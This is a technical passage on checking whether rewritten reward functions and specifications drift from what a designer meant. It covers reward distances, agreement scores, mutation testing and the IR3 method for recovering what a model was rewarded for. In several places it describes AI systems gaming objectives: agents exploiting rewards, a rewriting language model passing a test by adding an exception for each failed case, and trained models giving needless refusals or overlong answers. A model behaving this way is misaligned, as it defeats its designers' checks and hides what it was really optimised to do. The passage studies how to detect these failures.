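c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the actual next state and V(s) is the return that some fixed policy earns from s. Dividing c(R) by its size removes the scale, and the distance d is the gap between the two results. It is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

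J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment. The loss is therefore a share of what is at stake between the best policy and the worst. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such choice really does lose a lot. EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same.

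In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return actually lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a version that differed only by potential-based shaping was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, so such estimates could identify the most suspicious of several rewrites, but it would be much harder to set a fixed threshold for an alarm.

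Both distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. Fifty rewrites that each move the specification by 0.01 could add up to 0.5, or they could largely cancel out. Measuring the distance between the first and last versions directly shows how much drift has accumulated.

### Scoring new policies under the old reward

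Measuring the distance between two rewards doesn't take the learner into account. To do that, the designer can train a policy on the new reward and score that policy under the old one. This requires a training run, and the scoring has to happen throughout training as well as at the end. For example, a robot fully trained on the breakage-forgiven reward would pass. But if a robot that couldn't deliver yet learned to smash the cup, its new reward would rise from −1 to 0 while its old reward fell from 0 to −1.

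Such a divergence is a useful warning even without the old reward, if success is measured separately. Wang and colleagues' flooding rule works this way, and they describe it as a heuristic, not as proof of reward hacking.

Good scores can also depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent following either ranking goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the reward goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the full rankings would have revealed this problem, but scoring policies in the original environment could not have.

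### Judgements the rewriter has not seen

The old reward cannot reveal its own mistakes, so the designer should also judge some runs and keep the answers out of the rewriting loop. The agreement score of Muslimani and colleagues, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, then measures how well each version fits those answers:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

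In the paper's example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A driver who crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The reward matches their preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score in endless runs if both sides of each pair start from the same distribution of states.

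Suppose the office robot's designer judges single runs and considers the three desks equally good, the kitchen worse and a broken cup worst. The rewrites then compare as follows.

| Rewrite | EPIC distance from old reward | Agreement with designer | Old reward earned by a best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward doubled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk 1 only | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Breakage forgiven | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1 |

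The last column shows no problem with any of them. The agreement score falls by exactly the same amount for both harmful rewrites, although one ignores two desks and the other can teach the robot to smash cups, so someone has to look at the pairs behind the score to tell them apart. Most of the eleven practitioners who tested the score preferred a version with a plot of the two rankings, and two liked the bare score least.

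The choice of runs matters as much as the formula. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, and take theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs correlated closely with scores based on 1,200. This suggests that a small set may be enough to measure overall agreement, but it can easily miss a rare reversal.

### Trying to get bad behaviour past the specification

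A designer who knows some examples of bad behaviour can check that each new version still rejects them. Software can generate more examples by mutation, which means introducing small faults into a correct program, and then check whether the specification catches them. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Some of the faulty programs still passed, and a manual review of part of that group found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

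A program that looks faulty may meet a specification because it behaves exactly like the original program. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a specification weak only if there is a second program that provably meets it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One example program counts the extra rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, while a program that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

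A benchmark had labelled that specification strong. Among the benchmark's files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In a second benchmark, Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of 218 hand-assigned labels, and 19 of those 20 were weak specifications labelled strong. Their automatic search found evidence of weakness in 92% of the 3,323 weak specifications in the two collections, though the programs were short.

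Weak specifications also occur in large verified systems. Silva and colleagues describe how earlier researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. The altered system still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once.

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong only if it allows a single output for each input. By that definition, "any of the three desks" is weak, even though the designer meant to allow a choice. A check for drift should instead test the same faulty programs against the original and rewritten specifications, and report any that the original rejected but the rewrite accepts. This check would have exposed the weakened compiler theorem if the faulty programs had included a compiler that made endless programs stop.

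A specification can reject every bad run on the list and still be too weak, because the list may be incomplete. Huang and colleagues therefore ask a language model which impossible outputs could still pass, then add tests for them. Negative tests also cannot detect a specification that has become too strict. "Deliver to desk 1" rejects every bad run that the original rejected, and so does "false", which rejects every run. Almost all of AutoSpec's rewrites make the specification stricter, so a designer who uses it also needs a list of good runs that every version must still accept.

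### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a rewrite reverses the designer's verdict on a share p of all cases, and the designer judges n cases chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one reversal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Share of verdicts reversed | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 minutes |
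| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 83 hours |

If a rewrite reverses 1% of comparisons, checking 15 pairs, as in the lunar lander study, has only a 14% chance of revealing a reversal. If the designer also answers wrongly 5% of the time, 299 checks will produce about 15 false alarms along with three real reversals, so the designer has to recheck each disagreement.

By the same arithmetic, comparing the last version with the original takes fewer judgements than checking every rewrite. Suppose each of 100 rewrites reverses a different 0.01% of verdicts, so that the last version differs from the original on 1% of them. Comparing those two versions takes 299 judgements for a 95% chance of finding a reversal. Comparing each version with the one before it, using 299 new cases each time, gives the same chance but takes 29,900 judgements.

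A rare case may become more common during training, because the agent learns to seek whatever the reward overvalues. In the Mirage maze, random behaviour seldom reached the remote state, but an agent trained on that reward had a strong incentive to go there. Some of the cases used to detect drift should therefore come from policies trained on the new specification.

Searching for disagreements between the old and new versions requires far fewer judgments from the designer than asking about random cases. Software can apply both versions to 30,000 logged runs and show the designer only those on which they differ. If they differ on one run in 10,000, the designer has about three to judge. For formulas, software can find differences without logs by comparing the automata built from the two versions. For rewards, software could put the two versions on the same scale and train an agent on the new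 one minus the old, which would steer it towards runs whose reward the rewrite has increased. None of these searches will find a case on which both versions make the same mistake, so some random checks are still necessary.

A check also becomes less useful once the rewriting software can use its results. Suppose the software writes 50 candidates, each of which reverses a different 1% of verdicts, and tests all of them on the same 299 cases. Each candidate has only a 5% chance of passing every case, but the chance that at least one does is 92%. The software would adopt that candidate, though its perfect score would be very weak evidence that the rewrite preserved the original meaning. This can result from selection alone, but a language model that reads the failed cases can also exploit the test directly by adding an exception for each one.

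The racing-game system of Ma and colleagues uses the agreement score during its search, training agents only on the rewards that best fit an automated judge's earlier comparisons. This sensibly avoids wasting training runs, but those comparisons can no longer serve as an independent test of the final reward. The designer needs a separate set of comparisons, which the software uses only once, to test the version it proposes to adopt.

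### Recovering the objective from the trained model

The checks so far mostly examine the specification. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a trained language model and try to work out what its training rewarded. They compare it with the same model before that training. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and train a scoring network to pick out the first. Under a standard model of this kind of training, the score should approximate

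R(x, y) = log(π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt,

apart from a scale factor. An answer y scores highly if training made it much more likely.

They tested this on models trained with five known rewards. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. New models trained on the recovered rewards were nearly as good as the originals, winning 46–49% of comparisons against them.

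The next step splits the recovered score into features, such as long-windedness or unnecessary warnings. Beigi and colleagues look for features that contribute an unusually large amount to the score of answers known to exploit the reward, then use those features to detect other such answers. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen exploiting answer above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

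| Type of exploitation | Training reward alone | Simple rule for this type | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These are good results, and the method needs neither the training reward nor the training logs. A designer could compare the recovered reward with the original rubric to detect drift, even if nobody had logged the rewrites. Beigi and colleagues did not try this.

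The method works only after training, when the damage may already be done, and it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem. Beigi and colleagues write that it finds the features of each type of exploitation without anyone specifying what to look for, but the labelled examples already provide much of that information. They acknowledge that needing these examples limits its use for unanticipated problems, which include most silent drift. The method also misses any fault that the model had before training and kept to the same degree, because the ratio cancels it out.

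### What a reviewer can notice

The simplest safeguard is to show a person the changed lines. A reviewer would easily notice that desks 2 and 3 had been deleted from a formula. They would also see a change in one reward weight, but its effect depends on the other weights, the discount factor and the environment.

People are not good at predicting behaviour from a specification. When Muslimani and colleagues showed practitioners two reward functions and an expert's ranking of runs, the practitioners picked the better reward function 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). More than half of them did no better than chance. They reached 93% with the agreement score, which here reflected the task's own measure of success, and 95% when they also had the plot.

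Formulas are no easier to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that people misread even fairly simple temporal formulas, and made the same errors in two notations and two subject areas. *STL* (2023) reports that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. An expert's approval of a changed formula is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the formula still means what the designer intended. A reviewer would do better with the changed lines and a few runs on which the old and new versions give different results, described in plain words or shown as video.

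### When the drift is a correction

Every comparison with the original treats a departure from it as possible drift, even when the departure corrects a mistake. The participant who wrote the Hungry Thirsty reward that favoured drinking forever would probably have welcomed replacing it with a simple count of fed steps, but nearly every check would flag the change. The distance between the two rewards would be positive, the new best policy would score worse under the old reward, and many pairs of runs would be ranked in the opposite order.

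The comparisons can show where a change occurred but not whether it fits what the designer meant, so the designer has to judge the disputed runs. If they approve the new version, the log should record the case and their answer, and later versions should have to be consistent with that answer. The approved version can then become a second reference, but the original should stay in use because a designer who approves fifty small changes may not have noticed their combined effect.

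The designer also needs to see some ordinary behaviour, not only behaviour that triggered an alarm. The log of fifty deliveries to desk 1 could prompt the designer to ask about desk 3. But those deliveries satisfy both "any of the three desks" and "desk 1", so a search for cases where the two disagree would never find them.
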